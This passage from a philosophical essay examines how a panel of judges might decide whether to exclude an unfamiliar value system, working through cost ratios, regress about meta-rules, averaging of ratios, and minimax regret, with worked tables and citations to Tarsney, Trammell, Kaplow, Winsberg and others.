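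Dina can answer the charge of begging the question. Her premise is that extreme suffering may well outweigh almost everything, if the view is abhorrent at all. That isn't the conclusion in dispute, and two people who gave the premise the same weight could still disagree about whether the view is abhorrent. She has more trouble giving Ivo a reason to accept her threshold. She is undecided between two accounts of what would make his view abhorrent, but he doesn't have to share her indecision. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, raises a similar worry about weighting each moral theory by one's credence in it and choosing the option with the best average moral value. He concludes that this is the wrong way to decide which risks to impose on other people, partly because the resulting decisions are hard to justify, and he favours an approach that relies more on deliberation.

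### Counting the same revulsion twice

Moral views affect the outcome through the credence as well as the cost ratio, because values are most of the evidence about whether the Ordeal view is abhorrent. If Ann finds the view revolting, her revulsion can raise both p and L_in, and Ivo may suspect her of counting it twice.

One feeling can sometimes legitimately raise both the probability that a view is abhorrent and the expected loss from including it if it is. Suppose a judge begins with a probability of 0.90 that the view is not abhorrent, 0.09 that it is mildly abhorrent and including it would cause a loss of 2, and 0.01 that it is gravely abhorrent and including it would cause a loss of 200. L_ex is still 10. She then reads a detailed account of what the minds would go through and is revolted. She thinks this reaction is twice as likely if the view is mildly abhorrent as if it is not abhorrent,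 and three times as likely if it is gravely abhorrent. Treating her reaction as evidence, she multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2 and 3 and rescales them to add up to 1.

| Stage | Not abhorrent | Cost of 2 | Cost of 200 | Credence p | L_in | Threshold p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.31 | Include |
| Revulsion counted once | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 30 | 0.25 | Include |
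| L_in doubled afterwards | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 61 | 0.14 | Exclude |

In the second row, her revulsion raises both the credence and the cost, and this is not a mistake. If she trusts her reactions at all, a revolting practice is more likely to be wrong than an appealing one, and more likely to be very wrong if it is wrong. She makes her mistake in the third row, where she doubles the figure of 30 because it seems too low for something so horrible. Her horror had already raised that figure from 22 to 30, and counting it again changes her vote.

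Judges could guard against this by giving a probability for each of the three possibilities, instead of separately choosing a credence and deciding how bad a wrongful inclusion would be. Their revulsion could then affect only the probabilities. They might still overrate it as evidence. Ivo, who feels no revulsion, will probably say that theirs is better evidence about their upbringing than about his view.

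The overlap also occurs if the judges set a standard for the strength of the arguments rather than for the final credence. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Nonepistemic Values*, analyse inductive risk with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell a signal from noise. In this theory, the right standard depends on the costs of error and on the base rate, which is how common the signal is. Here the base rate would be the proportion of unfamiliar value systems that are abhorrent. Suppose Ben, whose cost ratio is 1, thinks that one in ten are. Then he should vote for exclusion only if the arguments he has heard are more than nine times as likely to turn up against an abhorrent system as against an acceptable one. If he thinks that half are abhorrent, the arguments only have to be more likely to turn up against an abhorrent system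 than against an acceptable one. This change in the base rate lowers the standard ninefold, as raising his cost ratio from 1 to 9 would. A judge who distrusts strange moral views can therefore end up near Ann's position even with a cost ratio of 1.

### Can anyone separate the two?

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that people can't reliably separate their credences from their values when they look at a decision, even one of their own. He imagines someone asking an expert on trucks whether there is time to cross the road. To say yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh being hit against getting across. The expert may be unable to say how much each judgment contributed to the answer, and an onlooker hears only the answer. Frank Ramsey, a founder of decision theory, noticed the same problem with bets. The odds that people will accept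 depend on their beliefs, but also on how much they care about money and whether they enjoy gambling. He compared isolating the beliefs to separating two forces that act together.

This is hard because the exclusion rule depends only on the product of r and the odds of abhorrence, and excludes whenever that product is more than 1. Ann's credence of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, which her ratio of 10 turns into a product of 15. Someone with a ratio of 1 and a credence of about 0.94 has the same product. The two would vote the same way now, and also after any new evidence that shifted their odds by the same factor. Ivo can't tell from Ann's vote whether she thinks his view is almost certainly abhorrent or merely too dangerous to risk, and if Winsberg is right, she may not know either.

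This doesn't revive the strong charge, because p and L_in can still be different quantities. Winsberg follows the philosopher Hilary Putnam in holding that facts and values are distinct, even though people can hardly separate them in practice. But the defence against the charge was that Ann estimates p and L_in separately, and apparently nobody can check that she has.

It also raises a problem for having a panel report its credence and leave the cost ratio to others. Many proposals for handling values in science require something like this, with one group passing its values to another. Winsberg thinks this is practically impossible, because the values that guide a decision are precise trade-offs among all its possible consequences. Telling the truck expert to err on the side of safety doesn't help much without saying how far. Winsberg adds in a note that even people who knew their own credences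 perfectly would usually be irrational to reveal them. Among the judges, for example, Ann wants the Ordeal view excluded, and Cara will vote for that only if her credence rises above 0.909. If Cara tends to trust Ann's judgment, Ann does better by announcing 0.95 than by admitting to 0.6.

Not everyone accepts that the problem is so serious. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey's claim that scientists should simply assign probabilities. Some experts do seem to assign them without letting their wishes affect the numbers. A weather forecaster who let a wish for sunshine affect her percentages would soon be found out, because anyone can count how often it rains on the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. No similar count can test a credence of 0.6 that the Ordeal view is abhorrent, so the judges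 lack this check even if Henschen is right about science.

### Choosing the right values

Dina might answer Ivo more boldly that her concern about suffering is not just her own preference, because it has better reasons behind it than his admiration for ordeals. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attribute a view of this kind to several philosophers of science, including Matthew Brown and Elizabeth Anderson. On this view, experience can count for or against a value, and scientists may rely on well-supported values when they draw conclusions.

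Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that scientists would first need a criterion for picking out the right values, and they doubt that anyone can find one that doesn't depend on values. If it does, the case for the chosen values will rest on those values or closely related ones. They compare this to the Mannheim paradox, named after the sociologist Karl Mannheim. According to the paradox, nobody can evaluate ideologies from a wholly neutral position, because the standards people have to use are at least partly ideological. Dina and Ivo have the same problem. Ivo's value system will do badly if Dina judges it by how much suffering it leads to, and the safe and comfortable future that Dina wants will do badly if Ivo judges it by how much it gives people to overcome.

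Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that even avoiding harm is a criterion everyone could accept, and cite studies in which liberals gave harm more weight relative to other moral concerns than conservatives did. Ivo's objection is more basic, because he may agree that harm is very bad but deny that suffering harms someone who overcomes it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also warn that groups with the power to decide which values are right may present their own as scientific fact. A majority that finds the Ordeal view repellent would have that power over the view's adherents.

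Uygun Tunç and Tunç also object to Douglas's rule that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but may not serve as evidence. They argue that people who can demand as much or as little evidence as they like can reach whatever conclusion they want. A limit on that freedom would have to come either from values, which raises the same problem again, or from purely scientific standards, which would bring back the value-free ideal.

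The exclusion formula has this weakness. If a judge's credence is above zero, a high enough cost ratio will always produce exclusion. At a credence of 0.01, any ratio above 99 is enough. A judge who picks a ratio in order to exclude the Ordeal view has assumed the verdict, even though every step of the calculation is valid, so Ivo's strong charge is fair against that judge.

In science, Uygun Tunç and Tunç would solve the problem by keeping social values out of the inference. They argue that the usual significance levels are less arbitrary than they look. The levels differ between physics and psychology because sample sizes and the share of true hypotheses differ, and researchers with opposite politics use the same levels. Winsberg thinks that following the convention is still a value-laden choice, since a scientist could depart from it if the stakes were high enough. A later version of the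 paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), presents freedom from values as an ideal for controlling errors over the long run and across many researchers. The judges can't adopt this solution because they have no record of true and false verdicts on value systems that they could use to work out a good error rate, and they may get to divide the long-term future only once.

Defenders of values in science think that people can use them without cheating. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, grants that the argument from inductive risk does not completely refute value-freedom, but argues that even a perfect scientist should sometimes use non-epistemic values (values other than the pursuit of truth) and can do so without wishful thinking. One precaution is to fix the standard first. Uygun Tunç and Tunç give the example of a man who throws ten darts, hits the bullseye six times and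 then announces that six out of ten makes a sharpshooter. This would impress nobody, though it might have if he had set the figure beforehand. The judges could likewise choose a cost ratio before learning which value systems are candidates for a share. That would stop them from working backwards from a verdict on the Ordeal view. The ratio would still come from somebody's values, so the weak charge would remain.

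People sometimes change each other's minds by appealing to values they already hold, although it may be true, as in the Mannheim paradox, that nobody can judge values from outside all values. When Newton turned against the slave trade, he wrote that its advocates would lose their case if they pleaded it before the country's wives and daughters, or before people who had wives or daughters. He was appealing to something those listeners already cared about. Ann could try this with Ivo by asking how many of every 100 minds would have to fail before he called off the project. If he says 40, he has accepted that suffering without triumph counts against the project and that enough of it would make the project wrong. They could then estimate part of L_in from a value they share. They would still disagree about the 60 who succeed, because Ann thinks that what happens to them counts against the project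 too.

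## What if we are also unsure about the cost ratio?

Fiona, another judge, has a credence of 0.3 that the Ordeal view is abhorrent. She has listened to Ann, Ben and Cara and can't tell whose cost ratio is right. She gives Ann's ratio of 10 a 40% chance, Ben's ratio of 1 a 25% chance and Cara's ratio of 0.1 a 35% chance.

She could adopt the likeliest ratio. That is Ann's, which puts the threshold at 0.091, so Fiona would vote to exclude. Or she could choose the verdict that is most likely to be correct. Ben's threshold of 0.5 and Cara's of 0.909 are both above her credence, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that one of them is right, so she would vote to include. (Averaging the costs is another possibility, with complications of its own.)

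Both rules sound reasonable, and Fiona's vote depends on which one she uses. But each rule is a claim about what people ought to do when they are in doubt, and she can doubt it just as she doubted the ratios. If she is only 70% confident that she should adopt the likeliest ratio, she needs another rule for the remaining 30%, and she can doubt that rule too. Doubts about a published probability may end after a few steps, but it is less obvious where Fiona's would end. A judge who wants to exclude Ivo's view can also pick the rule that excludes it.

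### Acting on a rule one doubts

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli described this regress in a 2014 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He wants morality to be something people can follow. Under traditional utilitarianism, he should do whatever will produce the most utility, but he never knows what that is. Utilitarians can tell him to maximise expected utility instead. But Sepielli isn't sure that utilitarianism is true, so he also needs a "meta-rule" for handling moral doubt, such as maximising expected moral value, and he isn't sure of any meta-rule either.

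Sepielli separates a problem about consistency from a problem about guidance. To see the first, suppose a philosopher called Tim advises a morally unsure woman to follow meta-rule A, and she replies that meta-rule B might be right instead. If Tim insists on A, he ignores the same kind of doubt that led him to offer A. If he offers a meta-meta-rule, it may conflict with A, and he will then have to explain which one she should follow. The second problem arises if a rule can guide people only when they are sure of it or have a further rule for their doubts. In that case, if they have doubts at every level, no rule ever guides what they do.

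Everyday life doesn't feel like that, and Sepielli thinks this is because most doubt isn't conscious. He wouldn't bet his life on which notes a guitar's strings are tuned to, but he can play an A7 chord on one without thinking, while on a banjo he has to work it out. People need rules only for the doubts they notice, and at some level they stop noticing any.

He doesn't find this reassuring. He imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. She could write the prescription now, or first drink coffee until she feels confident. The child's parents have no reason to prefer that she drink the coffee first. Ivo could say the same about a panel that stopped discussing the cost ratio once its members felt comfortable with it.

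Still, Sepielli thinks meta-rules are useful because they postpone recklessness, even if they can't eliminate it. Someone who takes a leap of faith still acts on a plausible rule (the doctor would never prescribe turpentine), but without considering the alternatives. Once the doctor has considered them, it would be odd to go back to her original rule and give no weight to others she now thinks may be right. Sepielli also compares moral reflection to gathering evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 is almost always worth something to the person deciding.

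This is good advice for Fiona. She should consider several ratios and several ways of combining them before she votes, even though she will eventually have to rely on something she hasn't examined. The advice is less helpful to Ivo, who bears the consequences wherever she stops.

### A rule that applies to people who reject it

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), argues that the regress shows something is wrong with the idea that people must accept a rule before it can bind them. His argument, simplified, goes like this:

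1. People may do something only if some true rule permits it and that rule applies to them.
2. Suppose no rule applies to people regardless of what they believe about it. Then anyone who gives some credence to a rival rule that forbids the action needs a higher-level rule to permit it.
3. Reasonable people have at least a little doubt at every level.
4. So reasonable people may never do anything.

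That conclusion is absurd, so Tarsney rejects the supposition in the second step and concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it. His argument is about imaginary agents who can reason instantly and without limit but have no special insight into moral truth. He thinks it extends to ordinary people because it would be strange to require them to consider more doubts than these much more capable agents must.

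He has another argument that doesn't involve a regress. Suppose a rule of rationality applied only to people who were at least 50% sure that it did. A woman who was 47% sure could then become certain that it didn't apply to her, just by noticing that she was less than 50% sure. And if believing something about rationality were enough to make it true, it would be hard to say what her original belief was about.

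The rule that Tarsney thinks applies to everyone is the enkratic principle. In its usual form, it requires people who believe they ought to do something to do it. To cover cases of doubt, he interprets it as a requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average over the moral views a person finds possible, weighted by her credence in each. (Tarsney uses this version because it is familiar, and is personally inclined towards a slightly different one.)

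Some philosophers would stop the regress earlier. Harman's view does this because, according to it, doubts about morality make no difference to what anyone should do. Tarsney answers with an abstract case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, retold here as a story. A donor thinks that either art or wilderness matters, but not both, and that each is equally likely to be the one that does. She can keep her money, which is worth 0, or give it to a trustee who will spend all of it on one or the other. Spending it on the thing that matters is worth 1, and spending it on the other is worth −2. She thinks the trustee is equally likely to choose either.

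Whether art or wilderness is what matters, the gift has an even chance of being worth 1 or −2, for an average of −0.5. So a rule that ignores her moral doubts requires her to keep the money, whichever moral view is correct. Suppose she also knows that the trustee has discovered which view is correct and will act on it. The gift is then certain to be worth 1, but the rule still requires her to keep the money, which she knows is worse. The rule fails because it leaves out the connection between what the trustee will buy and which moral view is true. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the right answer, since the gift is worth 1 in both of the situations she thinks possible. Tarsney considers this objection nearly decisive, though he notes that Pamela Robinson has defended the contrary view.

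This explains why Tarsney doesn't stop at the first level, but he also needs a reason not to go on to a third. His reason is that being rational means responding properly to one's beliefs about what there is reason to do. Fiona's doubts about how bad suffering is are doubts about her reasons, so they should affect her vote. Her doubts about whether to adopt the most likely ratio are doubts about rationality, so they needn't affect her vote. She would have to compare how much is at stake on different moral views, but Tarsney treats uncertainty about that comparison as more uncertainty about her reasons, so she would assign credences to the possible comparisons too.

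If he is right, Fiona can decide, but Ann and Cara still have no way to agree. The enkratic principle applies to both of them, and each can satisfy it by following her own beliefs about suffering and minority rights, so their thresholds will stay as far apart as before. Ivo could concede that Ann is perfectly rational and still see no reason to accept her threshold.

### When the levels converge

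The regress might also be harmless if the answers at successive levels get closer together. Tarsney discusses a result of this kind that Philip Trammell published in 2021. Trammell assumes that a person's options have scores on a single numerical scale, and that rules at each level take the scores from the level below and produce new ones. He proves that every option has a definite final score if there are finitely many options and five conditions hold:

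- The person gives credence to only a finite number of rules.
- Each rule is complete, so it gives every option a score in every case.
- Each rule is continuous, so slight changes in the scores from the level below produce only slight changes in the new ones.
- Whenever the rules at some level give an option different scores, its final score is strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- The correct rule is the same at every level.

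He also proves a version without the third and fifth conditions, in which the levels continue beyond all the finite ones. This version still requires a finite number of complete rules at each level.

The idea is that each level narrows the range of possible answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that Fiona has dropped Ben's threshold and is considering only Ann's 0.091 and Cara's 0.909, but is unsure how to average them. A strict rule puts 70% of the weight on the lower threshold, and a lenient rule puts 70% on the higher one. These rules give 0.336 and 0.664, which are closer together than the original pair. She then applies the same rules to the new pair, and so on. The table also shows a second version in which both rules favour the lower threshold, with the strict rule giving it 90% of the weight and the lenient rule giving it 60%.

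| Level | Strict, 70/30 | Lenient, 30/70 | Strict, 90/10 | Lenient, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 0.173 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.197 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.205 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Fiona doesn't have to work through the levels to find the limit. Call the lower candidate L and the higher one H. Let a be the weight that the strict rule puts on H, and b the weight that the lenient rule puts on L. The strict rule then gives L + a(H − L), and the lenient rule gives H − b(H − L). The gap between them is 1 − a − b times the old gap, which means it shrinks to 40% of its size at each level in the first version and to 30% in the second. But one quantity, bL + aH, never changes:

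b[L + a(H − L)] + a[H − b(H − L)] = bL + aH.

When the two candidates finally meet at some threshold t, this quantity equals (a + b)t. Therefore

t = (bL + aH)/(a + b).

In the first version, a and b are both 0.3, so t is 0.5, halfway between 0.091 and 0.909. In the second, a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, so t is about 0.21.

Fiona's credence is 0.3, so she would include the Ordeal view in the first version and exclude it in the second. She could also stop early, because both candidates are above 0.3 after one level in the first version and below 0.3 after two levels in the second.

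So convergence can give Fiona an answer even if her doubts never end, but that answer isn't neutral, because it depends on the weights. The impartial-looking threshold of 0.5 came from giving the strict and lenient rules weights that mirror each other, and somebody who thinks mass suffering is the greater danger would not have chosen those weights. Ivo can object to 90/10 and 60/40 for the same reason he objected to Ann's ratio. The answer also depends on the starting candidates. If Fiona leaves out a threshold of 0.99, averaging can't take her above 0.909.

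In the formula, a is 0 if the strict rule always takes the lower threshold. Then t equals L, even if the lenient rule puts only 1% of its weight on L, although convergence is slower because the gap shrinks by only 1% at each level. If, in addition, the lenient rule always takes the higher threshold, b is also 0 and the candidates never get any closer.

Trammell calls such rules stubborn. In his example, someone chooses between a gamble with a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing, and an option that is certain to be worth 0.0001. She is 99% confident that she should go by expected value and 1% confident that she should judge each option by its worst outcome. If she has the same doubts at every level, the gamble's score falls towards zero and she ends up preferring the certain 0.0001. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he can't completely rule out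 stubborn rules.

Tarsney thinks the conditions are too strong for convergence to be a general solution. Adopting the most likely theory isn't a compromise between theories, and choosing the option most likely to be right apparently doesn't produce scores on the required kind of scale. Fiona began with the same two rules, but applied them to ratios instead of moral theories. Tarsney adds that many moral theories are incomplete, and that a perfect reasoner should probably give some credence to infinitely many rules.

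### Stopping on other people's behalf

Tarsney and Trammell both write about one person with doubts, whereas the judges are several people who disagree. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, considers a problem closer to the judges', which is how people should design AI systems that make moral decisions affecting others. When people disagree about which decisions the system should make and which methods would produce them, she thinks designers should avoid arbitrary choices. But that leads to a regress much like the one about moral uncertainty. Robinson argues that existing strategies for dealing with such a regress stop it at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to put into practice, and she proposes a new strategy that she considers better.

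Both faults would trouble the judges. Suppose they agree on the 90/10 and 60/40 rules but not on how many levels to go through. A chairman who wanted to include the Ordeal view could stop after one level and adopt the lenient rule's 0.418, which is above Fiona's credence of 0.3. At the next level, both rules would have led her to exclude it. Going to the limit would prevent this, but the judges would first have to agree on the weights, and they have no more reason to agree on those than on the cost ratio.

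If each judge uses her own weights instead, Ann might choose 90/10 and 60/40 towards the lower threshold, and Cara might choose the same weights towards the higher one. Ann would end up at 0.21 and Cara at 0.79. Each would have accounted for her own doubts, and their thresholds would be closer than before, but the panel would still have no agreed way to choose between them.

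## Can a formula supply a ratio that favours neither side?

A panel that can't agree on whose weights to use might look for a formula that doesn't depend on anyone's. It could treat the two mistakes as equally bad, average the ratios that people propose, minimize the worst possible regret, or rescale the rival moral views so that each has the same amount at stake. All four rules look neutral in content because anyone can state them without mentioning suffering or triumph over it, but they are harder to keep neutral once somebody has to put numbers in.

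### Treating the mistakes as equally bad

Ben's ratio of 1, with its threshold of 0.5, is the obvious candidate for a ratio that favours neither side. Civil courts in the United States call this standard the preponderance of the evidence.

The usual defence is that neither mistake is worse than the other. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) quotes Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1970 that in a private suit for money, a wrong verdict for the defendant is no more serious than a wrong verdict for the plaintiff. This is plausible for that kind of case. A wrong verdict on a $10,000 claim leaves either the plaintiff or the defendant $10,000 worse off, and the court has no particular reason to care more about one of them.

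Kaplow still finds the reasoning weak. As far as he can tell, the main argument for the standard is that nobody sees a reason to use a different one. Some authorities add that society has little interest in who wins, but he questions why civil courts would then exist. He suspects that people like 50% largely because it stands out, and the only other numbers that do, 0% and 100%, have no appeal.

He asks readers to imagine doctors using the same standard, operating whenever the chance of disease was above 50% because society has no special stake in most patients' treatment. That would be absurd. Doctors consider what will happen to sick patients without the operation and to healthy ones with it. A safe antibiotic might be worth taking at a 10% chance of disease, while an amputation might not be worth having at 60%.

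The Ordeal view resembles the medical case more than the civil one, because most lawsuits are about something already done, while granting the adherents their 1% would license future conduct on an enormous scale. Kaplow treats the regulation of future conduct, such as licensing nuclear power plants and approving drugs, separately. He argues that the right threshold there depends on how much harm a refusal would prevent if the activity is harmful and how much benefit it would block if the activity is harmless. A drug that helps fewer than half of its users may deserve approval if it helps them dramatically and its side effects are mild. He notes that regulators don't ordinarily use the preponderance standard for such decisions, presumably because it would too obviously neglect harms and benefits.

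The scale of the stakes doesn't determine the ratio, though. As Kaplow points out, multiplying both sides of a balance by the same factor doesn't change which way it tips. If the long-term future matters a billion times more than anything courts decide, L_in and L_ex may both be a billion times larger, which would leave r unchanged. To justify any value of r, including 1, a judge has to make a claim about suffering or exclusion in particular.

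Someone who only wants to be right has a clear reason to use a ratio of 1. At a credence of 0.6, excluding the view has a 40% chance of being a mistake and including it has a 60% chance, so such a person would exclude it. This makes sense in a quiz where every wrong answer loses a point. Here it ignores whether the mistake leaves minds in torment or deprives a harmless group of its future, and Ann and Cara both think this matters a great deal. The rule is neutral in content, but of the three, only Ben has a reason to accept it.

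A threshold of 0.5 is halfway between Ann's and Cara's only because their ratios, 10 and 0.1, happen to be reciprocals, so its position doesn't show that it is neutral in effect. If Cara had chosen a ratio of 0.5, her threshold would have been 0.667 and the halfway point would have been 0.379.

### Averaging the ratios

Suppose Fiona ignores Ben's ratio and thinks Ann's and Cara's are equally likely to be right. She uses the average severity of each mistake, counting a wrongful exclusion as 1. A wrongful inclusion then counts as 10 if Ann is right and 0.1 if Cara is right, which averages 5.05. The threshold is 1/6.05, or 0.165. Fiona's credence of 0.3 is above it, so she votes to exclude.

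She could just as well have counted a wrongful inclusion as 1. A wrongful exclusion would then count as 0.1 if Ann is right and 10 if Cara is right. The average is again 5.05, but this time for wrongful exclusion. The ratio is therefore 1/5.05, or 0.198, and the threshold is 0.835. Fiona now votes to include, although the only change is which mistake she counted as 1.

This resembles a well-known puzzle in which you hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. Whatever amount you hold, the other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much. That averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should apparently swap. But once you have swapped, by the same reasoning, you should apparently swap back.

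*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering, describes the same pattern in moral uncertainty. One of his examples is very close to Fiona's problem. Jim has a fairly happy life until he gets cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before dying. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighs his suffering by ten to one. A negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. Suppose each is equally likely to be right. If both value the happiness at +10, the suffering is either −1 or −100, and Jim's life averages −40.5. If both value the suffering at −1, the happiness is either +10 or +0.1, and his life averages +4.05.

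Tomasik doesn't think this happens when people are only unsure about facts. Suppose we value happiness by counting how often certain neurons fire, and we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants. We have measured the human's happiness at 1, and the elephants' combined happiness has an even chance of being 0.5 or 2. The elephants' average of 1.25 is a good reason to choose them, because a unit of happiness means the same thing whichever figure is right. Fiona's two ratios come from different moral views, and she has no measurement for comparing their units. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* explains that, in Tomasik's view, the numbers a theory assigns make sense only within that theory. He believes the moral version of the puzzle can't be solved.

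Stakes are hard to compare across moral theories mainly because a theory would recommend the same actions even if someone multiplied all its values by 1,000. Its recommendations therefore can't show whether a serious wrong on that theory is worse than a serious wrong on another.

Fiona can see what she has been assuming if she writes it down. Let k be the number of times worse a wrongful exclusion is if Cara is right than if Ann is right. If Ann is right, wrongful exclusion costs 1 and wrongful inclusion costs 10. If Cara is right, they cost k and 0.1k. Since the threshold 1/(1 + r) is the same as L_ex/(L_ex + L_in), averaging the costs gives

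p* = (1 + k)/(11 + 1.1k).

| k | What Fiona assumes | Cost ratio r | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's and Cara's views agree on how bad a wrongful exclusion is | 5.05 | 0.165 |
| 10 | The worse mistake on Ann's view is as bad as the worse mistake on Cara's | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | The two views agree on how bad a wrongful inclusion is | 0.198 | 0.835 |

Fiona can get any threshold between Ann's and Cara's by choosing k, so her even split between the two ratios hardly narrows the answer.

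There is sometimes a good reason to choose a particular unit. *Moral Uncertainty* compares two kinds of utilitarian who agree completely about human welfare but disagree about whether animals count. We can naturally assume that saving a human life is worth the same on both views. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney also looks for principles that theories share and bases comparisons on them. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) requires the theories to agree on why something matters as well as that it matters. If Ann and Cara both thought that excluding a harmless group was bad, for the same reasons and to the same degree, k would be 1 and Fiona could defend 0.165. But Cara's ratio is low because she thinks it is especially bad for majorities to shut out minorities, so she probably wouldn't accept that premise.

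Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests avoiding the comparison by asking how much one would want an option if the theory were true. Fiona's answers would all be on one scale because all the desires would be hers. That may well be a sensible way for her to make up her mind, but it gives Ivo no reason to accept the result, since he doesn't share her desires.

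### Does the geometric mean help?

Fiona could also take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is √(10 × 0.1), or 1. This puts the threshold at 0.5. She gets the same threshold whichever mistake she counts as 1, because inverting both ratios only inverts their geometric mean.

The geometric mean removes the inconsistency, but Fiona still has to compare the two views. If she still wants to minimise her average loss, a threshold of 0.5 is right only if k is 10, so using the geometric mean assumes that a wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad on Cara's view as on Ann's. The result also depends on which ratios people propose, as did the convergence of Fiona's mirror-image weights on 0.5. Cara could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.909 by announcing a ratio of 0.001 instead of 0.1.

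Fiona also assumed that the two ratios were equally likely. The principle of indifference allows this if she has no reason to favour either, but the probabilities it gives depend on how she lists the possibilities. A ratio of 10 might be right because nobody may create a person as raw material for a triumph, or because extreme suffering outweighs almost everything. If she lists these reasons separately, she has three possibilities, and two of them give Ann's ratio. The geometric mean is then 2.15 and the threshold is 0.317. If she keeps Ann's reasons together and splits Cara's in two, the mean is 0.464 and the threshold is 0.683. A judge with a credence of 0.6 would exclude the Ordeal view using the first list and include it using the second.

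Treating every possible ratio as equally likely still favours one side. Suppose Fiona knows only that r is between 0.1 and 10. Most of that range is above 1, so this method makes her about 91% sure that wrongful inclusion is the worse mistake. But if she had started with L_ex divided by L_in, which must also be between 0.1 and 10, the same method would have made her about 91% sure that wrongful exclusion is worse.

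Fiona can keep the answer the same by splitting the probability whenever she splits a possibility, but only if she already knows the probability. If Ann's ratio has a 50% chance of being right, for example, each of the two reasons for it might get 25%. Fiona was relying on indifference to supply that 50%. She would instead need her own opinion about how plausible Ann's ratio is, which is a moral opinion. Averaging therefore stops being neutral in content once somebody chooses a unit and a list of possibilities. Those choices can move the threshold a long way in either direction, and anyone who loses by them can object to the moral assumptions behind them.

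### Making the worst regret as small as possible

Another approach uses no probabilities. In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the judges can grant the adherents any fraction x of their claim, and losses are proportional to the fraction granted or withheld. If the Ordeal view is abhorrent, the best choice was to grant nothing, and the regret is x × L_in. If it is not abhorrent, the best choice was to grant everything, and the regret is (1 − x) × L_ex. A bigger grant increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

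x × L_in = (1 − x) × L_ex

x = L_ex/(L_in + L_ex) = 1/(1 + r).

This is the same formula as for the exclusion threshold, but the result is now a share. Ann would grant 9.1% of the claim, Ben 50% and Cara 90.9%. The judges no longer need to agree on how likely the view is to be abhorrent, but they still need to agree on r.

The rule works better for choosing between medical treatments, where it is often used. The economist Charles Manski has studied planners who must choose between two treatments without knowing which is better (most recently Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*). *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) summarises some of his earlier results. When the evidence can't settle the choice, minimising the largest regret often means giving one treatment to some patients and the other to the rest. A planner who counts survivors gives the same weight to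 a death from wrongly choosing either treatment. The judges have no such common unit, so they would have to decide how many excluded adherents are as bad as one mind in torment.

Manski also considers whether a society might prefer to treat everyone equally, and how a planner who treats successive groups of patients can adapt. Neither point makes a partial grant more attractive here. A smaller grant creates fewer minds, but each suffers as much as it would have under a full grant. The judges couldn't learn much from a trial run, since Ann and Ivo would disagree about whether it had gone well.

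Ignoring probabilities also causes problems. Ann would grant 9.1% of the claim whether she were 99% sure that the Ordeal view was harmless or 99% sure that it was abhorrent. Any view on the list of possibilities receives something, however weak the arguments for it. And adherents who ask for 2% of the future instead of 1% will get twice as much, provided that both losses grow in proportion.

Fiona has an extra difficulty because she is unsure of the ratio. If she counts a wrongful exclusion as 1, the worst possible harm from a wrongful inclusion is Ann's 10, and she should grant 9.1%. If she instead counts a wrongful inclusion as 1, the worst possible harm from a wrongful exclusion is Cara's 10, and she should grant 90.9%. Averaging gave her an answer between these extremes, but here changing the unit moves her from Ann's answer to Cara's.

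Minimax regret is more plausibly neutral in effect than equal costs, because neither side loses everything and both face the same largest regret. But the regrets are equal only when measured by a particular person's ratio, so Ann would not regard Cara's division as even. A judge could accept the rule for her own reasons only if she accepted that ratio and was willing to ignore how likely the view is to be abhorrent.

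### Giving each moral view the same stakes

If nothing fixes the unit, the panel might choose one that gives no moral view an advantage. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed doing this by treating the best option in each decision as equally good on every moral theory and the worst as equally bad. He compared this to an election, in which every vote counts the same however strongly voters feel.

*Moral Uncertainty* supports the aim, which it calls "equal say": a theory's influence should depend only on how likely it is to be true. But it argues that Lockhart's method gives some theories too much influence. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the worst act is equally bad on both theories, a lie on the second is as bad as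 ten billion lives of agony on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. This would remain true if her confidence in the second theory fell to a millionth of a percent.

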